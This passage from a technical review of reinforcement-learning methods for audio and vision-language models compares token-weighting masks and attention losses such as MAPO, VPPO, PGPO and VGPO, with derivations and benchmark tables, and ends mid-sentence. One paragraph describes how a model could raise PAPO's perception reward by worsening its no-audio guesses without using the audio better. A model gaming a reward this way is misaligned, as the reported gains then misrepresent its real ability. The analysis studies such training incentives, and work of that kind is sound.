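Training treats the weights as constants, so no gradient passes through them. Otherwise the model could lower its loss by changing its entropies to shift weight between tokens, without improving any answer. If all the scores in a response are equal, each token's weight is $1/T$, as in GRPO. The mask does not change the KL penalty or the advantages.

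At the recommended $\tau_{\text{base}}$ of 1, the temperature for a response of 450 tokens, a typical length in these experiments, is $\ln 450 \approx 6.11$. A token with a score of 2 then gets $\exp(2/6.11) \approx 1.39$ times the weight of a token with a score of 0, compared with 7.4 times at a temperature of 1. Longer responses get flatter weights, with a ratio of 1.30 at 2,000 tokens.

The cap of 5 rarely applies at these lengths. If most tokens score near zero, a token needs a score of about 9.8 to reach the cap. That would mean a text-only model assigning equal probability to about 18,600 tokens, and a recording that removes all uncertainty about which one is correct.

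The image methods use much stronger weights:

- VPPO keeps the 40% of tokens with the highest scores in each response and gives the rest a weight of zero. It also multiplies the advantage of the whole response by a factor that starts at 0.9 for the response with the lowest average score in the batch and rises with that average.
- PGPO takes $\log(1 + S_t)$ and rescales it within each response to a number $I_t$ from 0 to 1. Tokens with $I_t$ below 0.4 get a weight of $I_t / 0.4$, and tokens above get between 1 and 3. It then rescales the weights to average 1.
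- PRPO passes its corrected score through an S-shaped curve from 0.1 to 4, with the midpoint set so that about a quarter of the tokens lie above it. It does not rescale the result.

PGPO and PRPO multiply the advantage by the weight, while MAPO multiplies the token's loss by it. The two methods are equivalent as long as the weights aren't negative, because the clipped loss is proportional to the size of the advantage.

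To compare them, take a response of 450 tokens in which 45 tokens score 2, another 135 score 0.5 and the remaining 270 score 0. These are the shares of the total weight (%) that each group would get:

| Method | 45 tokens scoring 2 | 135 tokens scoring 0.5 | 270 tokens scoring 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 10 | 30 | 60 |
| MAPO | 13 | 31 | 56 |
| PRPO (midpoint at 0.5) | 23 | 36 | 41 |
| VPPO | 25 | 75 | 0 |
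| PGPO | 52 | 48 | 0 |

Real scores would differ between the methods because they measure different things. Still, MAPO's mask keeps the weighting close to plain GRPO's, with more than half of the weight on tokens that do not depend on the source.

### Does it matter which tokens get the weight?

A mask could help just by leaving tokens out, regardless of which ones. Huang and colleagues tested this with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that drops the KL penalty and changes the clipping, sampling and averaging. Plain DAPO averaged 55.0% over the eight benchmarks. Keeping a random 40% of the tokens gave 54.8%, keeping the 40% with the highest entropy gave 55.7%, and keeping the 40% that depended most on the image gave 57.1%. So the visual score identifies useful tokens, at least for this model and training set.

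The same result undercuts the theory behind VPPO. Huang and colleagues derive that their mask reduces the variance of the gradient to roughly

$$\operatorname{Var}(g_{\text{VPPO}}) \approx k \cdot \mathbb{E}[\alpha^2] \cdot \operatorname{Var}(g_{\text{GRPO}})$$

where $k$ is the share of tokens kept and $\alpha$ the factor for the whole response. Nothing in the derivation depends on which tokens the mask keeps. A random mask with the same $k$ would reduce the variance just as much, and it didn't help.

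Huang and colleagues' comparison of hard and soft masks is less encouraging for MAPO. The soft mask gives every token a graded weight, calibrated to average 0.4, and reached 56.2%, compared with 57.5% for the binary mask. They count the soft mask's score as a gain of 1.2 points over DAPO, but the factor for whole responses reached 56.3% without any token mask. The soft version appears to include that factor, and if so, the graded weights added nothing.

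Experiments with PGPO support this. Ye and colleagues tested the two halves of their weighting separately on a 3-billion-parameter model, using MathVerse, a benchmark of mathematics with diagrams. DAPO scored 58.8%. Only raising the weight of high-scoring tokens gave 59.0%, only lowering the weight of low-scoring tokens gave 60.3%, and doing both gave 62.1%. On its own, lowering the weight of low-scoring tokens therefore helped more than raising the weight of high-scoring ones, and MAPO's mask barely lowers those weights. But strong weights can also reduce accuracy. When Ye and colleagues raised PGPO's threshold from 0.4 to 0.6, accuracy fell to 56.1%, below DAPO.

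Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Perception and Reasoning*, found that using a perception mask on its own can reduce accuracy. They scored each token by the absolute change in its log-probability when the image was missing, then trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on only the highest-scoring tokens, testing seven shares from 20% to 80%. Across five benchmarks, the resulting models beat ordinary GRPO in one of 35 comparisons. Their accuracy on MathVerse was 38.6–45.8%, against 50.8% for GRPO. Training only on high-entropy tokens, which they take to be the decision points of the reasoning, did less harm, with MathVerse accuracy between 49.3% and 50.8%.

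This conflicts with VPPO, where a perception-only mask beat full training. Both used the same base model and similar token scores, so the difference probably comes from something else. Lu and colleagues trained on 2,100 geometry problems, while Huang and colleagues used about 39,000 problems from many subjects. Lu and colleagues also chose the top tokens across a whole batch, which can leave some responses with hardly any training signal, whereas VPPO selects 40% of the tokens in every response. VPPO's selection may also not be purely perceptual, since the top 40% in one of Huang and colleagues' worked examples includes "Since" and "Therefore". No experiment separates these explanations. Some of Lu and colleagues' results also look like unstable training. On HallusionBench, keeping 30% of the tokens gave 69.3%, but keeping 80% gave 53.4%.

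Their own remedy is to weight both groups. The 30% of tokens with the highest entropy get a weight of 1, the 30% most sensitive to the image get 0.5, and all other tokens get zero. Tokens in both groups, about 12% early in training, get 1. This beat GRPO on all five benchmarks, by 1.0 to 2.2 points. When they raised the perception weight to 1.1, slightly above the reasoning weight, accuracy fell below GRPO on four of the five. A model has to read the diagram correctly and reason from it, and training that concentrates on the reading can neglect the reasoning. In an audio response, the answer comparison is mostly reasoning.

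### Weighting a score or rewarding it

Perception-Aware Policy Optimization (PAPO), an image method from 2025, makes the same comparison between an intact and a masked image but uses it to reward the model when its output changes under the mask. Li and colleagues note that the learning signal stays uniform across tokens.

The difference matters because a model can raise a reward in unintended ways. In the wagon example, the divergence between the two predictions is 1.76 nats. If training lowers the probability of "Horse-drawn wagon" without the recording from 0.1 to 0.001 and leaves the prediction with the recording unchanged, the divergence rises to 5.89 nats. The model has become worse at guessing without the recording but no better at using it. A mask does not create this incentive directly, since no gradient passes through its weights.

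Ye and colleagues say PAPO and VPPO need an entropy penalty, a loss term that discourages very uncertain predictions, to keep training stable. Some of that instability is unrelated to PAPO's reward. When Huang and colleagues trained DAPO without the penalty, entropy rose sharply, the model eventually wrote gibberish in a mix of languages, and average accuracy was 49.0% instead of 55.0%. Ye and colleagues also saw DAPO collapse near the end of training, so they reported its results from an earlier checkpoint. PGPO did not collapse in the same training, even without a penalty, which counts in favour of its weighting.

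The collapses also make it hard to compare gains across papers. Li and colleagues report 55.6% for DAPO on MathVerse, while Huang and colleagues report 68.3% for the same base model with the penalty. PRPO's 11.9-point lead over DAPO in average score is therefore weak evidence about the effect of token weighting. Its lead over VPPO is 1.7 points.

### What the mask alone changed in MAPO

Xiao and colleagues trained one version of MAPO with the mask but no attention loss, using questions from AVQA, a dataset about everyday sounds. Over 800 steps, accuracy on the training questions peaked at 0.790, compared with 0.757 for GRPO. The average response shrank from 477.0 tokens to 433.7.

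They also tested the mask on four audio benchmarks, using LoRA, a cheaper form of training that adds small trainable matrices to a frozen model. MMAU covers speech, sound and music, MMAR covers harder reasoning about all three, MMSU covers spoken language, and MMAU-Pro is a broader and more difficult successor to MMAU. These are accuracies (%), averaged over three seeds:

| Benchmark | GRPO | Mask only | Change |
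|---|---|---|---|
| MMAU | 73.70 | 75.37 | +1.67 |
| MMAR | 66.57 | 67.03 | +0.46 |
| MMSU | 76.61 | 76.55 | −0.06 |
| MMAU-Pro | 61.05 | 62.88 | +1.83 |
| Average | 69.48 | 70.46 | +0.98 |

The gain in the average seems too large to be seed noise, since the standard deviations are 0.14 for GRPO and 0.10 for the mask. It comes almost entirely from MMAU and MMAU-Pro. It is also surprisingly large for weights that differ so little from uniform. Some tokens may have much higher scores than the examples above assume, but Xiao and colleagues do not report how the weights were distributed. They also ran no control with random or shuffled scores, the comparison that supported the case for VPPO. So the mask helped, but it's less clear that it helped because its scores identify the tokens that depend on the recording.

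Xiao and colleagues interpret the shorter responses as a sign that the mask-only model learned to take shortcuts and skip the longer reasoning that connects the sound to the answer. This is possible, since training accuracy rose by more than three points and the benchmark average by only one, which would be consistent with a model that had partly learned patterns specific to the training set. Xiao and colleagues also point out that adding the attention loss made responses longer and improved benchmark results, but that loss changes attention as well as length, so the comparison cannot show that shorter responses caused the weaker results.

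The 9% drop in length could also be harmless, because a model that identifies a sound correctly may need fewer words to rule out the alternatives. Li and colleagues show an example in which PRPO gives a shorter response than its baseline, and they present the brevity as a benefit of better perception. If MAPO's mask mainly encouraged shortcuts, held-out accuracy would probably fall somewhere, but the only drop across the four benchmarks was 0.06 points on MMSU. Settling the question would require checking whether the shorter responses leave out repeated phrases, the description of the sound, or the comparison of the options.

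On the wagon question, for example, the mask-only model compared all four options. It rejected the wagon because a wagon would produce hoofbeats and creaking wood, called the sound "clearly metallic and mechanical", and answered "Train", as the starting model had. It did better on another question, correctly choosing factory machinery where the starting model had chosen a wind turbine. Its average attention mass on the recordings stayed near 0.025 throughout the 800 steps.

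## Why heavier token weights need not keep attention on the source

With the modality relevance mask alone, MAPO answered more questions correctly, but its average attention to the recordings did not rise. One reason to expect this is that the weighted loss has no term that measures attention. A token weight changes how strongly training encourages or discourages a word the model has already sampled, so training changes attention only where doing so makes the sampled words more or less probable.

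### The path from a token weight to attention

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Perception or Reasoning?*, trace this path for images, and it is the same for audio. When a head attends to position $j$, it collects a value vector $v_j$, which carries the information that the position passes on. At step $t$, the source $S$ therefore contributes

$$h_t = \sum_{j \in S} \alpha_{t,j}\, v_j$$

This contribution affects the output scores $o_t$, one for each token in the vocabulary, which the model turns into probabilities. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ depends on those probabilities. By the chain rule, its gradient with respect to the attention weights is

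$$\nabla_{\alpha} \mathcal{L} = \left(\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial \alpha}\right)^{\!\top} \left(\frac{\partial o_t}{\partial h_t}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_{o} \mathcal{L}$$

The rightmost factor gives the change in output scores that would lower the loss. The middle factor gives the change in the source's contribution that would produce that change in scores, and the leftmost gives the change in attention that would produce that change in contribution. A token weight multiplies only the rightmost factor. Rewards for good perception act on the same factor, because they change the advantage, which also multiplies it.

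An indirect path can still be effective. Language models learn nearly all their attention patterns this way, by predicting text. The more important question is whether the gradient favours the source at all, and carrying the calculation one step further gives the condition. Let $s_j$ be the rate at which attention to position $j$ raises the log-probability of the sampled token. Let $\bar{s}_S$ and $\bar{s}_{\text{text}}$ be the averages of $s_j$ over the source and the text, weighted by attention. If training adds a small amount $b$ to one head's scores for every source position, the weighted loss of the token changes at the rate

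$$\frac{\partial (w_t \ell_t)}{\partial b} = -\,w_t\, \rho_t\, \hat{A}\; m(1-m)\,\big(\bar{s}_S - \bar{s}_{\text{text}}\big)$$

where $w_t$ is the token weight, $m$ is the head's attention mass on the source, and the clipping is inactive. In a good rollout the advantage $\hat{A}$ is positive. Training then raises attention to the source only if the source supports the sampled word more than the text does. If the text supports it more, attention moves towards the text, and a heavier weight speeds up the move.

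Suppose the recording is of a train, and the model answers correctly. When the model writes "clattering" in its caption, the audio probably supports that word better than the question does, so training strengthens attention to the audio. When the model later writes "Train", its own phrase about steel wheels on rail joints may support the answer better than the audio vectors do. In that case, rewarding the rollout trains the head to attend to the text at that step.

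A token weight's effect on a head's scores also depends on the factor $m(1-m)$, where $m$ is the share of the head's attention on the source. This factor is 0.25 when $m$ is 0.5 and 0.024 when $m$ is 0.025, the level in MAPO's mask-only training. The same token weight therefore changes the scores about ten times less once the head has mostly stopped attending to the source.

These are deductions from the formulas, not measurements, and they hold for one head with everything else fixed. A model uses the same query and key matrices at every position, so what it learns on caption tokens can carry over to the comparison. A heavier weight might therefore sometimes keep attention on the source, but it need not.

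### Why the comparison gets less weight

Take a response of six tokens. Three belong to the caption and have a source-dependence score of 2, and three belong to the answer comparison and have a score of 0.1. MAPO's temperature for this length is $\ln 6 \approx 1.79$, so before rescaling the tokens get

$$e^{2/1.79} \approx 3.05 \qquad \text{and} \qquad e^{0.1/1.79} \approx 1.06$$

Dividing by the average, about 2.06, gives weights of 1.49 and 0.51, whereas GRPO would give every token a weight of 1. The mask therefore roughly halves the training signal in the part of the response where late-stage collapse happens.

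The comparison tokens score low because the caption is already in the prefix that both predictions share. After the model has written "metallic clattering, like wheels on rail joints", a text-only model can predict most of the argument for "Train", so the recording has little effect on the prediction.

However, a low score can mean either that the recording has nothing more to add or that it does and the model isn't using it, and the mask cannot distinguish the two. If a model ignores the audio while it compares the options, removing the audio hardly changes its predictions, so the score stays near zero even if attending to the audio again would have corrected the answer. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that the mask relies on the model keeping "some latent awareness" of the audio, and they find that the scores tend to fall as attention to the audio falls.

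The starting model still benefits from the audio after the midpoint of its responses. When Xiao and colleagues removed the audio at that point, its accuracy fell by 6 points, with a confidence interval that excludes zero.

When the model continued from the halfway point, it changed its original answer in 9 of 200 cases with the audio and 28 without it. From the quarter point, it changed 16 with the audio and 75 without it.

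The comparison could gain more than 6 points from the audio. The starting model may already attend to the audio very little at that stage, and a model that attended to it more might lose more when the recording was removed. But the model needed the audio to answer these questions, so the loss on an ordinary set would probably be smaller.

The six-token example exaggerates the change in weight because MAPO's temperature rises with response length. In a 450-token response where a quarter of the tokens score 2 and the rest score 0.1, the weights would be about 1.25 and 0.92, so the comparison tokens would lose only 8% of their GRPO weight. At realistic lengths, this loss matters less than the fact that the mask does almost nothing to encourage the model to listen during the comparison.

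Comparison tokens don't always score low on image dependence. In the geometry solution that Huang and colleagues scored with VPPO, even connectives such as "Since" were among the tokens that depended most on the image. A mask can reinforce a model's use of the source during reasoning, but it has much less to reinforce if the model has stopped using the source.

### What happens in a failed rollout

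Whether a heavier weight encourages a token or discourages it depends on the advantage. Take the earlier group with two correct rollouts out of eight, where the advantages are about 1.73 and −0.58. Multiplying the advantage by the token's weight and dividing by six gives the push on each token in the example:

| Tokens | Correct rollout, GRPO | Correct rollout, MAPO | Wrong rollout, GRPO | Wrong rollout, MAPO |
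|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each caption token | +0.29 | +0.43 | −0.10 | −0.14 |
| Each comparison token | +0.29 | +0.15 | −0.10 | −0.05 |

In a wrong rollout, the mask penalizes the caption about 49% more than GRPO does and the comparison about 49% less. If the model described the clattering accurately but then drew the wrong conclusion, most of the penalty falls on the accurate description. This too is a deduction from the formula, and nobody has measured it in MAPO.

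The advantages in a group add up to zero, so if all eight responses describe the sound in the same words with the same weights, their effects on the probability of that description cancel out. A net penalty requires accurate descriptions to be more common in wrong rollouts than in correct ones. This could happen by chance in a group of eight, or on questions where the accurate description is inconclusive and the language prior happens to favour the right option.

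Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Bad Seeing or Bad Thinking?*, raise the same concern about GRPO on images: a model may unlearn correct perception because the reasoning after it failed. Their method, Modality-Aware Credit Assignment (MoCA), has the model write what it sees and what it concludes in separate blocks. A text-only model then tries to answer the question from the visual descriptions alone. If it succeeds but the original model's answer was wrong, MoCA assumes that the reasoning was at fault and softens the penalty on the descriptions:

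$$\hat{A}_{\text{protected}} = \hat{A} + \alpha_{\text{protect}}\,|\hat{A}|$$

With $\alpha_{\text{protect}} = 1$, for example, a penalty of −0.58 would disappear. If the text-only model fails too, MoCA increases the penalty on the descriptions. MAPO's mask has no such check, so it increases the penalty on source-dependent tokens even when they are accurate.

To test this routing, Wang, Xu and colleagues removed it and kept only a general reward for good descriptions. Accuracy fell from 86.6% to 83.1% on V\*, from 87.0% to 84.3% on InfoVQA (questions about infographics) and from 74.2% to 72.5% on HRBench (high-resolution images). It hardly changed on tests that depend more on reasoning, and rose by 0.3 points on MathVista. These results are consistent with ordinary penalties damaging perception. But they removed the protection and the extra punishment together, so the test doesn't show how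 much the protection contributed.

The check sometimes rejects sufficient descriptions. Human annotators judged 640 of 979 descriptions sufficient to answer the question, but the text-only model failed on 90 of those 640. Wang, Xu and colleagues say the protection makes MoCA robust to such errors. In a failed rollout, however, MoCA should be vulnerable to them, because it treats a description as bad and penalizes it more when the text-only model fails.

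### What the mask-only model did

Xiao and colleagues report that the mask-only model's attention stayed near 0.025 throughout training. They compare this model's attention only with that of versions that add an attention loss, so it is unclear whether attention would also have stayed flat under GRPO alone or whether the mask prevented a fall.

The average also combines the two stages of a response, the caption and the comparison. If a quarter of the tokens belong to the caption, attention masses of 0.07 in the caption and 0.01 in the comparison average to 0.025, and so do masses of 0.04 and 0.02. Attention during the comparison could therefore have doubled without changing the average, if attention during the caption fell. A flat average shows that the mask did not raise attention overall, but it gives little information about when the model attended to the source.

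In one example, Xiao and colleagues tracked attention to the audio while three models answered the same question about two speakers: the starting model, the mask-only model, and full MAPO, which adds the attention loss. In the first two models, attention to the audio declined midway through the response, both on average across heads and in the head with the highest attention. Both wrongly concluded that "both speakers show sadness". Full MAPO kept more attention on the audio and gave a different answer.

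The source-dependence scores in this example followed the same pattern. Full MAPO's scores kept fluctuating late in the response, which means the audio was still affecting its predictions. The example fits the deduction that low attention and low scores go together, but it is a single question chosen as an illustration.

The wagon and factory examples have no attention traces, but they show where the responses changed. On the factory question, which the mask-only model got right, the starting model described rushing air and a rhythmic "thwop", while the mask-only model described a powerful machine with moving parts and a high-pitched whirring. The improvement was already in the caption, which the mask weights most heavily, so the model then only had to match the new description to the options.

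On the wagon question, the mask-only model's description was already wrong. It described metal moving over joints in a track, with a low rumble and a screech. Full MAPO described hoof-like, irregular sounds in the same recording and answered correctly. The mask-only model's comparison did name hoofbeats as a sign of a wagon, so it identified the right evidence to look for, and attending to the audio again at that point might have revealed it.

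Together, the two cases suggest that better captions can raise accuracy without changing how the model compares answers. They don't prove this, because the mask-only model may have attended to the wagon recording during the comparison and misidentified it again.

### From caption to comparison

Xiao and colleagues ran the starting model and full MAPO on 200 questions from MMAU to examine the comparison stage directly. They located the turn from caption to comparison by searching for phrases such as "Next, evaluating the choices", then compared attention in short windows before and after it. The phrases marked a clear turn in 166 of the starting model's responses and 157 of MAPO's, including 143 questions where both models had one.

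Attention mass fell at the turn in both models, by 0.0194 in the starting model and 0.0159 in MAPO. The models differed much more clearly in per-key attention preference, which corrects for the number of text tokens. This preference fell by 0.313 in the starting model and rose by 0.033 in MAPO. Since it is a logarithm, attention per audio token relative to attention per text token fell by about 27% in the starting model and rose by about 3% in MAPO.

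On the 143 shared questions, the difference between the models was 0.338 (95% confidence interval 0.260 to 0.420). Using the head with the highest value instead of the average gave 0.314 (0.154 to 0.470). Dilution therefore does not fully explain the starting model's drop in attention to the audio, at least at this turn.

Similar falls in mass can produce such different changes in preference because the preference measures proportional change. A fall of 0.02 is about 29% of a mass of 0.07 but only 5% of a mass of 0.40. If MAPO attends more to the audio from the beginning, its attention mass can fall by about as much at the turn while it keeps most of its preference for the audio. The result may therefore reflect a general increase in attention to the audio rather than one specific to comparing answers.

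This analysis did not include the mask-only model, which is its main gap. Full MAPO differs from the starting model in its reinforcement learning, mask and attention loss, and any of these could have contributed to the difference. The claim that the mask alone fails to keep attention on the audio during the comparison therefore rests on the sadness example and an average that combines both stages. Running the same analysis on the GRPO and mask-only models would test this claim directly.

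### Whether stronger signals help where perception is the problem

If token weights reliably improved the use of the source, stronger weights should help most on tasks where the model fails because it misreads the source. Yang and colleagues tested this on images with a measure called Perception and Reasoning Attribution (PARA). For a given model and benchmark, they collect the set $F$ of questions that the model gets wrong. Stronger models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Luna, describe each image in detail without seeing the question. The original model then tries again with a description. If $P$ is the set of errors that this corrects, the perceptual headroom is

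$$\text{PH} = \frac{|P|}{|F|}$$

In one example, Qwen3-VL-4B had to find where two lines cross on an economics graph, and it incorrectly read the crossing at a real GDP of 500. It answered correctly when given a description that placed both lines at 400, so the question counts towards perceptual headroom.

Reasoning headroom is measured with the roles reversed, so the original model describes the image and a stronger model answers from that description. Perceptual and reasoning headroom can overlap, because either better perception or better reasoning may be enough to correct the same error. On MathVista, perceptual headroom was larger than reasoning headroom for all four models tested, even though the benchmark is meant to test mathematical reasoning.

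The measure is useful but rough. Yang and colleagues used 200 questions per benchmark, so a model with 90% accuracy has only about 20 errors to analyse. Each missed question is also retried several times, with different descriptions and with or without the image, and one success is enough to count it toward perceptual headroom. On multiple-choice questions some successes will be lucky guesses, so the measure overstates perceptual headroom.

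They then varied the strength of two methods. In VPPO, they lowered the share of tokens that the mask keeps, which concentrates training on the tokens that depend most on the image. In Vision-SR1, they raised the weight of the perception reward. Neither change systematically produced larger gains on benchmarks with more perceptual headroom. This is consistent with the indirect path, since a stronger signal does not necessarily lead the model to use the image better.

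The evidence is fairly weak, though, because it depends on the slopes of lines fitted to a small number of benchmarks. Yang and colleagues report that the gains from reinforcement learning shrink as perceptual headroom grows. These are their GRPO results for the seven benchmarks they trained for, with the gains converted to percentages of the starting score:

| Benchmark | Headroom, 2B model | Gain (%), 2B model | Headroom, 4B model | Gain (%), 4B model |
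|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-Vision | 0.22 | +34.1 | 0.32 | +22.4 |
| MMMU | 0.41 | +5.4 | 0.46 | +3.3 |
| PerceptionBench | 0.43 | −6.2 | 0.42 | +3.6 |
| MMMU-Pro | 0.46 | +11.4 | 0.43 | +6.1 |
| VisNumBench | 0.54 | +0.6 | 0.54 | +4.8 |
| MME | 0.55 | +8.5 | 0.38 | −0.4 |
| ScienceQA | 0.73 | +2.4 | 0.70 | +2.4 |

In both models, MATH-Vision has the least perceptual headroom and by far the largest gain. The other six benchmarks show no downward trend on their own. ScienceQA also had little room to improve, since the models started at 86.1% and 91.7%. The trend line depends so heavily on MATH-Vision that it is a poor way to tell whether a stronger mask changed the slope.

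The indirect methods also improved perception somewhat. The 2-billion-parameter model scored 21.3% on PerceptionBench after GRPO, 22.8% after VPPO and 23.7% after Vision-SR1. On VisNumBench, which tests the ability to judge numbers and quantities in images, it scored 35.3%, 37.6% and 41.1% respectively. Yang and colleagues say that their strength tests do not show these methods to be ineffective.

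For contrast, they tested On-Policy Attention Distillation (OPAD), which includes attention directly in its loss. As they strengthened that loss, the relationship between headroom and gain moved from negative to roughly flat. A flatter relationship does not necessarily mean better perception. In their main comparison, OPAD gained less than GRPO on MATH-Vision in the smaller model and scored 20.3% on PerceptionBench, below GRPO's 21.3%. Because OPAD's overall gains were moderate, they then developed another attention-based method, GRAD.

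### Cases where indirect training raised attention

Reinforcement learning can increase attention to the source without a loss term that targets attention. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?*, took models from three vision-language families that had already had supervised training and compared them before and after reinforcement learning. In all three families, the reasoning tokens attended more to the image afterwards. The increase was concentrated in the middle and late layers, and the early layers hardly changed.

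Li, Li and Zhou's measure averages attention over heads, reasoning tokens and image tokens, but doesn't correct for the amount of text, so a change in response length could explain part of the increase in attention to the image. The extra attention also did not come with a consistent improvement in vision. They counted the questions that a model answered correctly with the image but incorrectly with a black image in its place. This score did not rise steadily from the base model through supervised training to reinforcement learning.

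Token weighting has also coincided with higher attention late in a response. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Visually-Guided Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning*, recognised that visually grounded tokens near the end tend to have low scores and so get too little training signal. Their method, VGPO, compensates for this. Its score $\rho_t$ measures how similar the model's internal vector for a token is to the average vector of the image tokens, on a scale from 0 to 1, so it needs no second pass with an altered image. (This $\rho_t$ is unrelated to the probability ratio in GRPO.) The compensated score is

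$$w_t = \rho_t \left(1 + G_t\, \beta\, \frac{t}{T}\right)$$

$G_t$ is 1 for the 20% of tokens with the highest scores in the second half of the response, and 0 for all others. With $\beta = 0.3$, a selected token gets a 15% boost at the midpoint, rising to 30% at the end. VGPO rescales these scores and uses them to adjust the advantages of individual tokens and of whole responses.

After this training, Qwen2.5-VL-7B attended more to the image throughout its responses on four benchmarks, and its attention declined less towards the end. VGPO averaged 65.3% over ten benchmarks, compared with 62.2% for DAPO and 63.9% for DAPO with VPPO-style weights. So attention to the image can hold up better under a weighted policy loss when the weights favour late grounded tokens, which MAPO's mask does not do.

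The late boost may not be the cause of the increase in attention. Wang, Xiong and colleagues say they compared attention before and after VGPO. If "before" means the untrained model, the increase could come from reinforcement learning in general, as in the models that Li, Li and Zhou studied. A comparison with DAPO, or with VGPO without the boost, would separate the boost's effect from that of reinforcement learning in general.

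When Wang, Xiong and colleagues applied the compensation over the whole response instead of only the second half, average accuracy fell to 53.5%, well below DAPO. They suggest that extra emphasis on the image early in the response distracts the model from the question. But a loss of nearly 12 points is surprisingly large for such a small change in the weights, and unstable training could also explain it.

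The image results suggest that MAPO's mask could have raised attention to audio in layers the flat average doesn't cover. Xiao and colleagues measured that average only in the last five layers, and reinforcement learning also raised attention in the middle layers of the vision-language models.

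## Attention losses that raise total attention to the source

Ordinary reinforcement learning can raise attention to the source as a by-product, as Li, Li and Zhou found for images, but its loss doesn't require this. An attention loss adds a term computed directly from the attention weights. This term falls when the source gets more attention, whether or not the source helps predict the next word.

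MAPO's version starts from $a_t$, the attention mass of the strongest head in each of the last five of the model's 48 layers, averaged over those layers. Each token gets the penalty

$$\ell_t^{\text{attn}} = -\log(a_t + \varepsilon)$$

where the constant $\varepsilon$ keeps the logarithm finite. If $\varepsilon$ is negligible, the penalty is 3.69 at an attention mass of 0.025 and 1.02 at 0.36. For one rollout, Xiao and colleagues combine the penalties into

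$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{attn}} = \min\big(\hat f\,|\hat A|,\; 3\big)\; \frac{1}{N} \sum_{t} \left(\frac{t}{T}\right)^{\kappa} \tilde\nu_t\, \ell_t^{\text{attn}}$$

where the sum covers the $N$ tokens that pass a word filter. The other factors determine how much each token and each rollout counts. MAPO adds $\eta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{attn}}$ to the weighted policy loss and the KL penalty, with a recommended $\eta$ of 0.1.

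### Which tokens and rollouts carry the penalty

The word filter tags each word by part of speech and keeps only nouns, verbs, adjectives, adverbs, numbers and a leftover class that includes sound words. It excludes words such as "the" and "of", which should depend little on the audio. The filter is coarse, though, because it also keeps the verb "is" and the adverb "therefore".

The inverse relevance weight $\tilde\nu_t$ reverses the mask by giving more weight to tokens with smaller $|\Delta h_t|$. It is proportional to $\exp(-|\Delta h_t|/\tau_T)$, averages 1 over the tokens that pass the gate, and is capped at 5. If all six tokens in the six-token example pass, the caption tokens get 0.33 and the comparison tokens 0.95 before rescaling. Dividing by the average gives 0.51 and 1.49, which are the mask's weights with the two groups swapped.

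The time weight $(t/T)^\kappa$ makes later tokens count more. At the recommended $\kappa$ of 1, it rises in equal steps from 1/6 to 1 over the six tokens. Together, the two factors give the caption tokens weights of 0.09, 0.17 and 0.26 and the comparison tokens weights of 0.99, 1.24 and 1.49, so the comparison carries 88% of the total weight.

In longer responses, the time weight produces nearly all of this effect. In the earlier 450-token response, the first quarter of the tokens score 2 and the rest score 0.1. If content words are evenly spread, the time weight alone puts 94% of the penalty on the comparison, and adding the inverse weight raises this only to 95%.

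The inverse weight also penalizes every low source-dependence score as if the model had failed to use the recording, even when the recording provides no further information. A content word that can be inferred from a correct caption therefore gets one of the largest penalties.

Rollouts count differently too. The factor $\hat f$ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0.1 for a correct one, to avoid disturbing reasoning that already works. It multiplies the size of the advantage without its sign, so the loss pushes attention up in good and bad rollouts alike. With two correct rollouts out of eight, each wrong one gets a factor of 0.58 and each correct one 0.17. Positive and negative advantages cancel within a group, so under a simple right-or-wrong reward the wrong rollouts always supply 1/1.1, or 91%, of the total. (The cap of 3 never applies, because no advantage in a group of eight can exceed about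 2.65.)

If all eight rollouts fail in the same way, every advantage is zero, and both the policy loss and the attention loss disappear. Questions that the model always gets wrong because it stops attending to the audio would then provide no training signal to correct this. Some signal can return only if the rollouts differ in format or consistency, which also count toward MAPO's reward.

### The pull on attention

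Take one head with attention scores $z_i$, weights $\alpha_i$ and attention mass $m$ on the source $S$. Changing one score changes the mass at the rate

$$\frac{\partial m}{\partial z_i} = \begin{cases} \alpha_i (1-m) & i \in S \\ -\alpha_i\, m & i \notin S \end{cases}$$

Let $\Gamma_t$ be the product of all the weights on token $t$'s penalty, which training treats as constant. For the strongest head in one of the five layers, the chain rule gives

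$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{attn}}}{\partial z_i} = -\frac{\Gamma_t}{5\,(a_t + \varepsilon)} \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial z_i}$$

Gradient descent on the attention loss raises the scores of audio tokens and lowers those of text tokens. Unlike the policy loss, the attention loss does this even when the text supports the sampled word better than the audio does.

The total pull on the source scores is proportional to $m(1-m)/(a_t+\varepsilon)$. If the five layers have similar masses, $a_t$ is about $m$, and with a negligible $\varepsilon$ the pull is roughly proportional to $1-m$. It is nearly at full strength when the head puts almost no attention on the recording, and it fades as that attention approaches 1. The logarithm therefore restores the pull at low attention, where the policy loss's factor of $m(1-m)$ is small and token weights have little effect.

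This assumes that $\varepsilon$ is tiny, which may be wrong. Xiao and colleagues list it as 0.1, label it "Advantage Floor / Stability", and use the same symbol in the formula for the advantage. These are the factors for both possibilities:

| Attention mass $m$ | Policy loss, $m(1-m)$ | Attention loss, $\varepsilon$ negligible | Attention loss, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.20 |
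| 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the pull starts at a fifth of its potential strength, grows until the mass reaches about 0.23, and then weakens.

### What the formula leaves open

Only the strongest head in each of the five layers receives this gradient, so five heads can satisfy the loss for a given token while all the others keep attending to the text. The change seems to have been broader in practice, since full MAPO kept its per-key preference for the audio on average across heads and layers. Other parts of its training may have contributed to this.

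The loss also doesn't specify which part of the recording to attend to. It pushes up each audio token's score in proportion to the attention the token already gets. If a head gives the low rumble in the wagon recording ten times as much attention as the hoofbeats, the loss pushes up the rumble's score ten times as hard, which can strengthen the wrong interpretation. Full MAPO did pick out hoof-like sounds in that recording, but this may be due to the policy loss, which depends on the answer.

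### Varying the strength

Xiao and colleagues trained for 800 steps with several values of $\eta$:

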